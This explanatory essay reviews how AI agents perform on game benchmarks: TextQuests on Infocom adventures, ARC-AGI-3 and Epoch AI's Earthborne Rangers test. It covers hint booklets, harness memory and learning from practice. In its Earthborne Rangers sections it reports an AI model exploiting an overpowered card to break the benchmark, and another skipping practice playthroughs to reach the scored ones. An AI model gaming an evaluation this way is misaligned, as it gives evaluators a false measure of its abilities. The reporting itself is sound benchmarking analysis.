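One of the best-known delayed traps is in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a game from 1984 that follows Douglas Adams's comic science-fiction stories. Data Driven Gamer's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (2022) describes falling into it:

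1. The player, as Arthur Dent, is drinking beer in a pub with his friend Ford Prefect shortly before aliens destroy the Earth. The pub sells a cheese sandwich, but the player has to examine the shelves to find this out, and Ford is urging Arthur to hurry.
2. Outside, a small dog runs up to Arthur. The player can walk past it without any apparent harm.
3. The Earth is destroyed. Arthur escapes on one spaceship, gets thrown out of it, and ends up on another.
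4. A machine on the second ship sends the player into a series of short scenes. One takes place aboard an alien battlecruiser, which belongs to a microscopic fleet. The dog swallows it with the player inside.

To prevent this, the player has to buy the sandwich and give it to the dog. In Howardism's walkthrough *Earth, as Arthur*, the dog is so absorbed in eating that it ignores the passing fleet.

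Data Driven Gamer first assumed that the solution required doing something on the battlecruiser. The machine selected scenes at random, so getting back there took several attempts. Data Driven Gamer eventually looked up the answer in a walkthrough and had to restart the game.

The player gets a second chance to feed the dog, as Hardcore Gaming 101's *Hitchhiker’s Guide to the Galaxy, The* also notes. In another scene, the player relives the opening as Ford. But the universe ends if Ford doesn't repeat certain things he did the first time, which discourages experimenting. A reader of Data Driven Gamer adds that if Arthur bought the sandwich and kept it, the pub has none left for Ford.

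This trap is harder to diagnose than the delayed deaths discussed earlier. A player who did 64 things before dying can find the fatal one by repeatedly halving the list. Here the mistake was not buying the sandwich, so it isn't on the list, and the number of things the player might have done instead is almost unlimited.

Knowing about the danger isn't enough to avoid it either. Near the beginning, the game describes the dog gulping, and Data Driven Gamer connected this with the battlecruiser before turning to the walkthrough. But even a player who knows the dog will eat the fleet has little reason to look for a sandwich in the pub, or to think one would help.

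A player who has been warned about another trap in the same game needs little more help to avoid it. Ford offers Arthur a towel, and if Arthur takes it, Ford walks away and leaves him to die. Readers of the books are especially likely to take it, because the books describe towels as among the most useful things in the universe. But the harm follows quickly, so a player can learn from one death not to take the towel.

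### Twenty-five games in 500 steps

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* is one of 25 Infocom games in TextQuests, a benchmark that appeared in July 2025. According to Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), these games can take people more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions. Each language model played every game once with the official hints and once without, for up to 500 steps. The models had no outside tools but could see the full game history.

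The researchers marked checkpoints that a player has to pass to finish a game and measured progress through them as a percentage. They did not use the games' own scores, which partly reward exploration and cleverness, so a player can finish the detective game *The Witness* without getting the maximum score.

A model could easily recover from a death, because the software saved the game after every command and let it return to any earlier step. The model also kept its record of what had happened, so it could learn from a mistake and then undo it. A model that met the hungry dog on the battlecruiser could go straight back to the pub, provided it had traced its mistake to there.

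In both conditions, the model received the text of the "feelies", the printed items that came in the game's box and sometimes contained information needed to solve a puzzle. In the hints condition, it also received the game's entire *InvisiClues*, an official booklet that answered questions about each puzzle with increasingly explicit hints. The table shows results for eight of the 18 models.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Gap in percentage points | Games finished with hints |
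|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.2 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 29.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.4% | 60.5% | 34.1 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 57.2% | 32.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 14.7 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 1.1 | 0 |

No model finished any game without hints. For the first five models in the table, hints raised average progress from 27 to 60 per cent.

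Hints helped some of the other models much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini made almost the same progress without hints, but with them Gemini gained 37 points, GPT-4.1 15 and Grok 3 mini 10. Using a long guide therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from playing without one. In Crafter, too, GPT-4 got little out of Hafner's paper unless its harness took it through a series of questions.

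These models are now more than a year old. The Center for AI Safety has continued to test new ones on text adventures, as its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes. Text adventures are among the five tests in the text ranking on its AI Dashboard, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in late 2025. A model's place in that ranking depends on all five tests, including coding and expert reasoning, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would do without a hint booklet.

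### Warnings and answers

The gap in TextQuests between playing with and without hint booklets reflects the value of both warnings about dangers and solutions to puzzles. TextQuests did not test these separately, but the booklets show how closely the two can be connected.

The hints for the dam in *Zork I* only give solutions. They tell the player to turn a bolt with a wrench after activating the control panel, and they explain which buttons to use. A player without them would be stuck but not in danger. The booklet for *Wishbringer* advises the player to keep an umbrella because a wish for rain will not work without it. A player who had left the umbrella behind might not find out why it mattered until much later. Another *Wishbringer* hint saves wasted effort by revealing that a locked gate cannot be unlocked and that the player should leave by a different one.

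Most of the gap between results with and without hints probably comes from the puzzle answers in the booklets. Without hints, even the best model passed less than a third of the checkpoints on average, so it would often have been stuck on a puzzle long before an early mistake mattered. The language models of 2024 had a similar problem in NetHack, where they usually died before they reached the rarer hazards.

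The researchers also compared play with and without the ability to return to earlier steps. After 500 steps, this ability had added more than 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6 points for Grok 3 mini. But in the main test, the models could return to earlier steps both with and without hints, and Gemini still gained 37 points from the hints. Its main difficulty without them must have been working out what to do rather than recovering from mistakes.

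The 500-step limit may also have widened the gap. A model without hints must spend many of its steps exploring and trying things that don't work, while a model with the booklet can go more directly to the solution. Given several thousand steps, the model without hints might catch up a little, though this is less likely on a puzzle like the sandwich, where more exploration in the wrong part of the game would not help.

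A better test would split each booklet into two versions, one with only warnings, such as "do not leave the Earth until you have dealt with the dog", and one with only solutions to puzzles the player can already see. If the warnings alone produced a large improvement, hidden hazards would be a major cause of the poor scores. Some hints would be hard to classify, such as "Feed the sandwich to the dog", which solves a problem the player does not yet know about.

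### Decades of walkthroughs

A model that plays without the booklet is not learning from scratch. People have posted walkthroughs, maps and hint books for these games online for decades, and models have probably read many of them in training. In *Zork I*, for example, one room is so loud that the player cannot do anything useful there until they type "echo". Aiken (2026) reports in *zork-bench* that some models typed it as soon as they walked in, with no sign of having worked it out.

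Yet models often played *Zork I* badly. *Playing With AI* (2026) reports 40 games, five for each combination of model and prompt. A game ended when the character died or when the model gave up or ran out of moves, so the model could not return to an earlier point as it could in TextQuests. The basic prompt told the model little more than that it was playing Zork and should reply with valid commands. By Aiken's reading of the results, the average score was about 50 out of 350 points. The models could also use their earlier chats, so the games were not strictly independent, but any practice this gave them can't have helped much.

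In Aiken's own tests, most models found at most a couple of treasures in 500 turns and discovered less than half the rooms. Aiken also invited newcomers to play the game for an hour. They got about as far as the models, except Claude Sonnet, which did better than they did. The comparison is informal, but it is surprising that models trained on so much written advice did not easily beat people who had never played.

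The gap in TextQuests is therefore closer to the difference between having a guide at hand and having read it during training, among billions of other pages, than to the difference between having local know-how and having none. BALROG's models had the same trouble using what they had learned about NetHack. A model with no trained-in knowledge of the Infocom games would probably score lower than these models did without hints, so the full value of the guides could be greater than 30 points.

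To counter memorised answers, Aiken's harness has a mode that changes the facts of the game, so that a jewelled egg in a tree becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom. As of April 2026, Aiken had not published results from this mode. A model might still recognise the puzzle if the mode changes only names and places, so changing the solutions as well would be a stricter test. Another approach is to choose a little-known game, such as Earthborne Rangers, the subject of Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026).

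### Losing track of the past

Long games caused problems that good hints or memorized walkthroughs would not necessarily solve. As the record of a TextQuests game grew, which could exceed 100,000 tokens, models began to make errors about their earlier actions. Some treated an object as picked up when it had not been. In *Zork I*, one model left a matchbook in the Atlantis Room but later gave the Studio as the place where it had dropped it. Models also walked in circles and became more likely to repeat old actions than to make new plans.

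The models were especially bad at finding their way. All the leading models struggled with the maze in *Zork I*, which is confusing for people too. But in *Wishbringer*, most models also had trouble getting back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used on the way up, which were still in their context.

These mistakes would make it much harder to trace a disaster back to its cause. TextQuests gave the models a complete record of the game, but this helped only if they could find the right part and read it correctly. The harness also discarded most of the model's thinking after each turn and kept only a brief explanation of its action. A model that had decided against buying the sandwich might later have no record of considering it.

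### Adventures without a walkthrough

Newly written games avoid the problem of memorised solutions. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) tested four types of agent on six text games generated for the purpose, again with up to 500 steps. The best type kept a long history of its play in its context and completed an average of 47.7 per cent of the stages in each game's main quest. The other three, which worked with much less text at each step, averaged 30.0, 24.1 and 19.3 per cent. The best agent finished one game in 192 steps.

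The 47.7 per cent can't be compared directly with progress in TextQuests, because the games and checkpoints differ. But it shows that an agent can get a fair distance in an adventure that nobody has written a guide to. Memory used many tokens, however. In five of the games, the best agent read about 52,000 tokens per step, at least 15 times as many as any other agent.

A smaller example shows how quickly results can change. James's *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* describes poor results on a home-made dungeon with ten rooms. Its first main puzzle is a rotating room with only two openings. To turn the room, the player must find a handle and fit it to a crank elsewhere. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 later became the first to collect the three keys and get out. The agent had no published solution to remember, but James had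 put a diagram of the rotating room next to the crank, so the player could see what the puzzle was. Infocom's players could not see this when they walked past the dog.

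## ARC-AGI-3: new games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games made of coloured squares, and nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. A model playing a newly written text adventure has no walkthrough to remember, but it still knows what lamps, keys and doors are for. In ARC-AGI-3, most of this knowledge doesn't help. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of AI, released the games on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.26 per cent for the leading AI models, but by November one model had scored 100 per cent.

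### Games nobody has written about

According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last action. Nothing happens until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

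ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes one of the public games. The player moves around a map and has to take a symbol through several changes before bringing it to a matching object. The player has to work out all of this, including the goal, from what happens on the screen.

The designers built the games using only ideas that people do not need to be taught. In the games, objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. There are no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green never means "go". The games' names are secret because a name might give away the goal.

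Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for testing companies' models, and the last 55 are for a competition. Nobody outside the project can write a guide to the hidden games, so a model cannot have been trained on one. ARC Prize bars the companies from keeping data from the tests, though it accepts that a little may leak over time.

A model may still have practised on similar games. The technical paper argues that models had probably practised on puzzles like those in two earlier ARC tests, which were static. Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the number codes used in those tests, although its prompt did not mention them. A company could also generate many games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The model would still have to learn the rules of each hidden game from scratch, but it would already be familiar with this kind of game.

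### Counting actions

ARC Prize set its standard by testing the games on more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game, with no instructions and about 20 minutes to finish. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

When ARC Prize says that humans score 100 per cent, it means that each game has been beaten by at least one person. Most people could not beat them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that players beat the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest game beat it, but only two of 14 beat one of the hardest.

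The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)².

The typical person is the median of those who completed the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives an example in which this person needs ten actions. An AI that also needs ten scores 100 per cent, one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Thinking between actions does not lower the score. An AI can earn up to 115 per cent on a level by using fewer actions than the typical person, but its score for a whole game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

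Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. An agent that completed only the first two levels of a six-level game, using twice the typical number of actions, would score 3.6 per cent. A very low score therefore doesn't mean that a model learned nothing. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the typical number of actions on a level.

This scoring penalises learning by brute force. StochasticGoose, the best program in a 2025 trial of the games, tried many clicks to learn which ones changed the screen. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions and scored 12.58 per cent. The programs that learned Crafter over a million steps would have been penalised for the same reason.

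### What went wrong in the spring

At the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the technical paper, 0.50 per cent. The next versions did no better, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of these two models to find out why. Researchers used AI tools to compare the models' reasoning with the correct strategies, then checked the findings by hand.

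The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container first and then use the paint to copy a pattern in the corner.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 thought the symbol-matching game was Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted actions testing that idea. GPT-4 similarly trusted its prior knowledge too much in the altered Crafter worlds, where it assumed that diamonds still required an iron pickaxe.

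Success sometimes misled the agents. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. A cook who only boils bitter manioc can be similarly misled, because boiling can remove the bitter taste but leave harmful amounts of cyanide.

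Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early, whereas GPT-5.5 often generated the right idea along with several others but did not commit to it.

### From 8 to 100 per cent

Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 1.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize changed its prompt around this time, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable. But scores then improved by far too much for the new prompt to be the likely cause.

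| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
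| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the October and November scores without naming the harness, so they may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7 per cent. Smaller models still scored much lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8 per cent in October and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8 per cent.

Astra needed fewer actions than people, although before the launch ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more, even in the games it could solve. With maximum reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter harness, Astra beat the typical person on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. The comparison leaves out people who failed a level, which makes the human standard harder to beat. But ARC Prize paid people extra for finishing a game, not for saving actions, so some may have acted before thinking.

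### How Astra kept track of the rules

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. One game had coloured parts that the player could lengthen, shorten and turn. Astra recorded their lengths, the cell to click for each operation, and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another, it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

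These notes connect an action to its effect and the effect to a plan, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had often failed to do. Claude Opus 5 had worked this way before Astra. In July, it turned games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened, so that Astra could find mistakes in its rules before relying on them. A check like this might have exposed Opus 4.7's mistake about teleporting. The people in the San Francisco tests had no such tools, so it isn't fair to compare their play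 with Astra's in PRO-LONG.

### What the harness let it remember

In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own memory features, preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps, and condensed long conversations so that Astra could build on its earlier work. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

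| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting when its earlier reasoning was preserved than at the highest setting when it was not. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, probably because it did not have to work things out again.

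Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but perhaps a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the reply, which the standard harness preserves.

The 99.9 per cent is a reasonable measure of what Astra could learn by playing, because the Provider Adapter gave it no advice about the games, only better access to its own thoughts. People taking the test could also remember why they had tried something. The 62.7 per cent also depends on how well Astra could write things down for a reader who remembered nothing else. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* instead treats the gap between the scores as a reason to doubt the higher one.

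A harness can also contain human know-how, but this helps less reliably in new games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent in a variant of another game, but in a different game the model scored zero with or without it. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs' The Duck, which won a June contest for open-source agents, did worse with hand-made tools. AutoAscend's programmers could fill their NetHack bot with useful rules because they knew the game, but nobody can write such rules for a game they have never seen.

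Once someone has played a game, their notes can help others. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by the software company Agno, reports that an agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 per cent with manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels after earlier practice runs, and Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* shows that it used 7,891 actions in one of these runs and 7,189 in another. These scores are not comparable with those for the hidden games, because the agents already had notes on the games they were playing. A manual might contain the solution to each level, as an Infocom hint booklet does.

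### What it costs to fail

A player can lose an ARC-AGI-3 game. Some games have enemies, and the symbol-matching game gives the player three lives. After a defeat, the only permitted action is a reset, according to ARC Prize. But ARC Prize's *Start or reset game instance* explains that if the player has acted since the level began, the reset restarts only that level. The player keeps any completed levels and can remember what went wrong. In some games, the player can also take back a mistake with the undo button.

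The main penalty for dying is therefore a few wasted actions. Counting actions only partly accounts for risk. According to the technical paper, it does so because an agent that acts less is exposed to fewer dangers, but a reckless agent can still outscore a careful one. Suppose a typical person needs 40 actions for a level. A reckless agent dies after five actions, learns from this and then finishes in 30. Even if all 35 count, it scores more than 100 per cent. A careful agent that explores safely for 20 actions and then finishes in 30 scores only 64 per cent. In a game with permadeath, the reckless agent's death would have ended its game.

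ARC Prize itself points out that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". Deterministic means that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. No square can kill just one visitor in a hundred, so a player never needs hundreds of lives to discover such a hazard, and a single repeat will confirm that an action is fatal. Fixed rules also make Astra's method unusually effective, because a program that correctly predicts what happens in a situation once will be right whenever that situation recurs.

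Mistakes can do harm later in a game, but the delays are short. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes to complete all its levels, whereas a mistake in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* can ruin the game hours later. The closest thing to an Infocom trap that ARC Prize describes is a level where an unlucky early choice prevented the player from finishing in the fewest possible actions, though the player could still win. ARC Prize then changed the human standard from the second-best player to the median, partly so that this kind of bad luck would matter less.

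ARC Prize's selection process also makes serious hidden hazards unlikely. ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of about ten newcomers finished it within half an hour, and the designers revised or dropped any that were too hard. A game that regularly defeated everyone who hadn't read a guide could not have passed. Surviving at Cooper's Creek would probably have been too hard by this standard, since none of the three explorers worked out how to live there without help.

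Astra's scores are strong evidence that a capable newcomer can work out unfamiliar rules quickly without a guide, at least when the rules stay the same and mistakes do little harm. Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker's "improvisational intelligence" is a good description of what it did. But Henrich's examples are about places where newcomers kept failing, and ARC Prize removed games like that before any model could play them.

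## Earthborne Rangers: practice, notes and a strategy guide

Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, takes much longer to learn than the games in ARC-AGI-3. An experienced player needs two to four hours to play its opening section once, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a test called EBR-bench around the game to find out whether AI agents get better at an unfamiliar task by repeating it. The agents showed no improvement in July 2026, but by October several models did improve with repetition, and GPT-6 Astra had found a trick so effective that Epoch banned it.

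### The same five days, ten times over

The player travels around a map, deals with animals and obstacles, and pursues missions. A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days, but the test covers only the first five. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current version, in which an agent plays these five days ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the agent's result is the better of the last two. The score is the number of objectives achieved out of 21, which are a mix of completed missions, unlocked rewards and notable events. Nobody tells the agent the objectives, so it has to discover them.

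Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the agent is given the rules. Its prompt includes a short version of the rulebook, and it can look up the full rules, any card and a map. But it gets no advice on how to play well. It probably didn't learn much about that in training either, because the game is obscure and, according to Epoch AI, the internet has little useful advice on this version. The game consists almost entirely of text on cards, so poor vision is not much of a handicap.

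The agent has more trouble retaining what it learns. Software condenses the record of its play whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times in a single playthrough. The agent can keep notes, which are its only reliable way to preserve specific details, so in effect it has to write its own guide and follow it. A lesson from the second playthrough is unlikely to reach the ninth unless the agent wrote it down.

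### How fatigue hides its cost

Before each playthrough of Earthborne Rangers, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. An enemy's attack causes *fatigue*, which moves cards from the top of the deck to a separate stack, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The number of cards left therefore measures both the player's health and the time remaining in the day.

Careless play seems to do little harm at the time. A player who hurries past a hostile animal to reach an objective makes progress straight away and loses only a card or two that they had not yet drawn. But losing those cards leaves the player fewer rounds before the day ends.

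In July, Epoch AI compared two leading models with an expert and with random play. The table's last column is based on the assumption that all five days are alike.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |

These figures fit a simple formula. If each round uses up one card and fatigue removes f more, the deck lasts 24 / (1 + f) rounds. This may be one reason a careless player learns little from being slightly more careful. Reducing fatigue from 3.5 to 2.5 per round lengthens the day by only a round and a half, which is easy to miss in a game with so much luck. Reducing it from 1.6 to 0.6 adds nearly six rounds.

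Fatigue is a delayed hazard, but it should otherwise be fairly easy to learn about, because the rulebook explains it and it is common. An agent that plays 7.7 rounds a day gets about 300 rounds of experience in eight practice playthroughs. If it recorded how long each day lasted and how it had dealt with threats, it could look for a connection. It would still have to learn which threats are worth dealing with and which cards to spend on them.

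### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

In the July tests, agents played the five days either 10 or 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. Over 30 playthroughs, Epoch AI found no improvement in the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced player had achieved. They did not get better at avoiding fatigue either. They often chased objectives recklessly and failed to make full use of their cards.

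Epoch guessed that newcomers would achieve between 0 and 8 objectives in their first playthrough, mostly towards the lower end, and expected the models to start better than many of them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were about a year older, by starting from a higher score. Epoch saw no sign that the newer models learned any better during play.

Part of the problem was that the agents experimented too little. The choice of deck is the most important decision in a playthrough, since the strongest deck might allow twice as many objectives as the weakest. Counting only the main choices of four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, there are 32 types of deck, so an agent with 24 practice playthroughs could try three-quarters of them once. Every model Epoch examined used its favourite type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and at least one used nothing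 else. If anything, newer models experimented less. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

Trying a new deck every time also has drawbacks, because one playthrough is a poor test of a deck and a player needs some repetition to learn tactics. But an agent that never changes its deck can't find out that the deck is limiting its performance. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro even gave up practice by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted.

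Epoch acknowledged that a simple change to the set-up might have improved the results. It had informally tried letting agents run code and using harnesses designed for programming, but saw no significant improvement. The standard for human play was also rough at this stage, since it came from one experienced player's account of a recent playthrough.

### Advice from an experienced player

Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. With this guide, the models achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the basic ten-playthrough test, still well short of 20. Epoch considered this a modest gain because the guide practically gave the models the answers.

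On 27 July, Epoch introduced a more detailed guide that recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow in the game. It improved scores more than the earlier guide did, probably because a list of steps leaves the player fewer decisions. With general advice, such as using few resources to deal with threats, the player must still decide many times in every playthrough which threats matter and which card to use. GPT-4 had similar trouble in some of the altered Crafter worlds, even with the true rules in its prompt.

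But the more detailed guide may also have contained better information, and its choice of deck alone could be worth several objectives. Like the Infocom hint booklets, it combined different kinds of help. Giving some agents only the deck and others only the steps would show how much each contributed.

In July, models could benefit from a human-written guide but not noticeably from their own notes. Epoch wondered whether there would be a period in which models could use other people's notes but not write equally useful ones. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich similarly describe people as far better at adopting a working method than at inventing one alone.

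### Measuring what practice adds

Comparing an agent's early and late scores in the same run is an unreliable way to measure learning. An agent that knows only the last playthroughs count may spend the early ones experimenting, so a rise at the end might only mean that it has started trying to score. From 27 July, Epoch AI therefore also gave agents just two playthroughs and told them to score as highly as possible at once. It then calculated

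learning gain = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs without practice.

An agent that achieves 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning gain of 3. An agent that achieves 18 both times has a learning gain of zero, even though it is a much better player.

At first, the models' learning gains were indistinguishable from zero or negative. A negative gain may be due to chance, but practice can also do harm if an agent writes down a false lesson and keeps following it. Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the test, found that agents failed to correct contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies.

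### The auditors' objections

Generality Labs reviewed the original version of the test at the end of July. It praised the game as "extremely well constructed" but argued that, as a test of learning, EBR-bench "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up did not bring out all the learning the models were capable of. It recommended making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before the software condensed their record, and giving them many more playthroughs.

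Epoch AI declined to add the reorganisations and the warnings because it wants to measure how well a model keeps its notes in order and copes with losing context. It had already begun testing 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but stopped in September because the extra practice had little effect and cost a lot. However, the models in those tests may have had little to gain from any amount of practice, so the result is weak evidence of how a model that does learn would use the extra playthroughs.

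Epoch's own experiments partly support the auditors. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the software condensed its record at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the record was much longer. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower at 250,000. A detail of the harness could therefore matter about as much as the first strategy guide. But this cannot explain why GPT-5.5 failed to improve at the launch, because Epoch was then using the setting with which GPT-5.5 scored higher.

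Epoch accepts that EBR-bench probably does not measure the most that models can learn, and prefers to test how models and their usual software perform "out of the box". That is useful to know, but a low learning gain therefore does not prove that a model cannot learn from practice.

### Fifteen people play the same game

Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, Epoch AI paid 15 people $30 an hour to play under conditions as close as possible to the agents'. They came from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators and varied in their experience of games, including Earthborne Rangers. Two dropped out, and the rest could spend up to 60 hours on ten playthroughs, or finish early if they announced beforehand which two playthroughs would count. They had almost the same information as the agents, and Epoch strongly discouraged them from looking for help online.

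A score of at least 10 earned a 25 per cent bonus, and a score of at least 15 earned 50 per cent. Epoch described the first level as "better than AI" and the second as "expert performance", which suggests how far behind the models were that summer. The highest score anyone has achieved so far is 21, the maximum.

A person can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch had to measure human learning differently. It subtracted each person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the two that counted. This could exaggerate learning if people didn't take the early games seriously, but the records showed that they tried hard from the start. Epoch also estimates that people need a couple of hours to absorb the rules, while a model can read them in moments, so some of a person's gain may come from learning rules that a model can use from the beginning.

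### One overpowered card

In September, GPT-6 Astra did far better than any earlier model. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises that researcher's reports, it got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had also used the card, but unlike the best player in the human study, none had worked out how to make full use of it.

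On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from the reference materials. It agreed that using the card was legitimate but wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called Astra's discovery a creative way to break the benchmark. NetHack's developers had reacted similarly to pudding farming.

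There is a reasonable case against the ban. A way around fatigue would be more valuable than skill in managing it to someone who had to survive in this wilderness. Seeing what others have missed in a card everyone can read is also a good example of the intelligence a newcomer might bring to a strange place. Once one player has found the trick, they can pass it on in a short note.

But finding a shortcut is different from learning to deal with the hazard. An expedition with enough food would never have needed to learn about nardoo, and would have been no better prepared if the food ran out. Similarly, Astra's perfect scores are little evidence of how well it could manage fatigue without the card.

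The perfect scores are also weak evidence that Astra learned from practice. It could look up any card before playing, so it may have recognised this card's power by reading. In that case, it would have scored almost as well without practice, and its learning gain would be close to zero. The gain would be large if Astra had to play with the card to discover its power.

Epoch tested several other leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference, so it left most older scores in place. It replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results under the ban, and also published a score without the card for Astra. The best human player was allowed to use the card, so the comparison now favours the human.

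As of early December, Epoch AI reports that leading models have scored above the median human on average since Astra's release, and have occasionally matched the best human. Some of the improvement since July may come from changes to the test. Epoch originally averaged the scored playthroughs but now takes the better of two. If scores typically vary by about two objectives between playthroughs, this change alone adds about one objective to the score. Since 21 August, the prompt has also stated more clearly that agents must discover the objectives for themselves.

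### Better notes by October

Changes in the scoring affect the measured learning gain less, because Epoch scores runs with and without practice the same way. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting. Other leading models gained between two and three. Epoch reports that more capable models have tended to take better notes and gain more from practice.

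Opus 5.5's gain is nearly a quarter of all the objectives, which is more than the first strategy guide added in July, though the comparison is rough because the models and scoring were different. The smaller gains are less certain. Epoch now usually runs each experiment five times, and if results vary by about two objectives between runs, a gain of two could easily be partly luck, while a gain of five would be much harder to explain that way.

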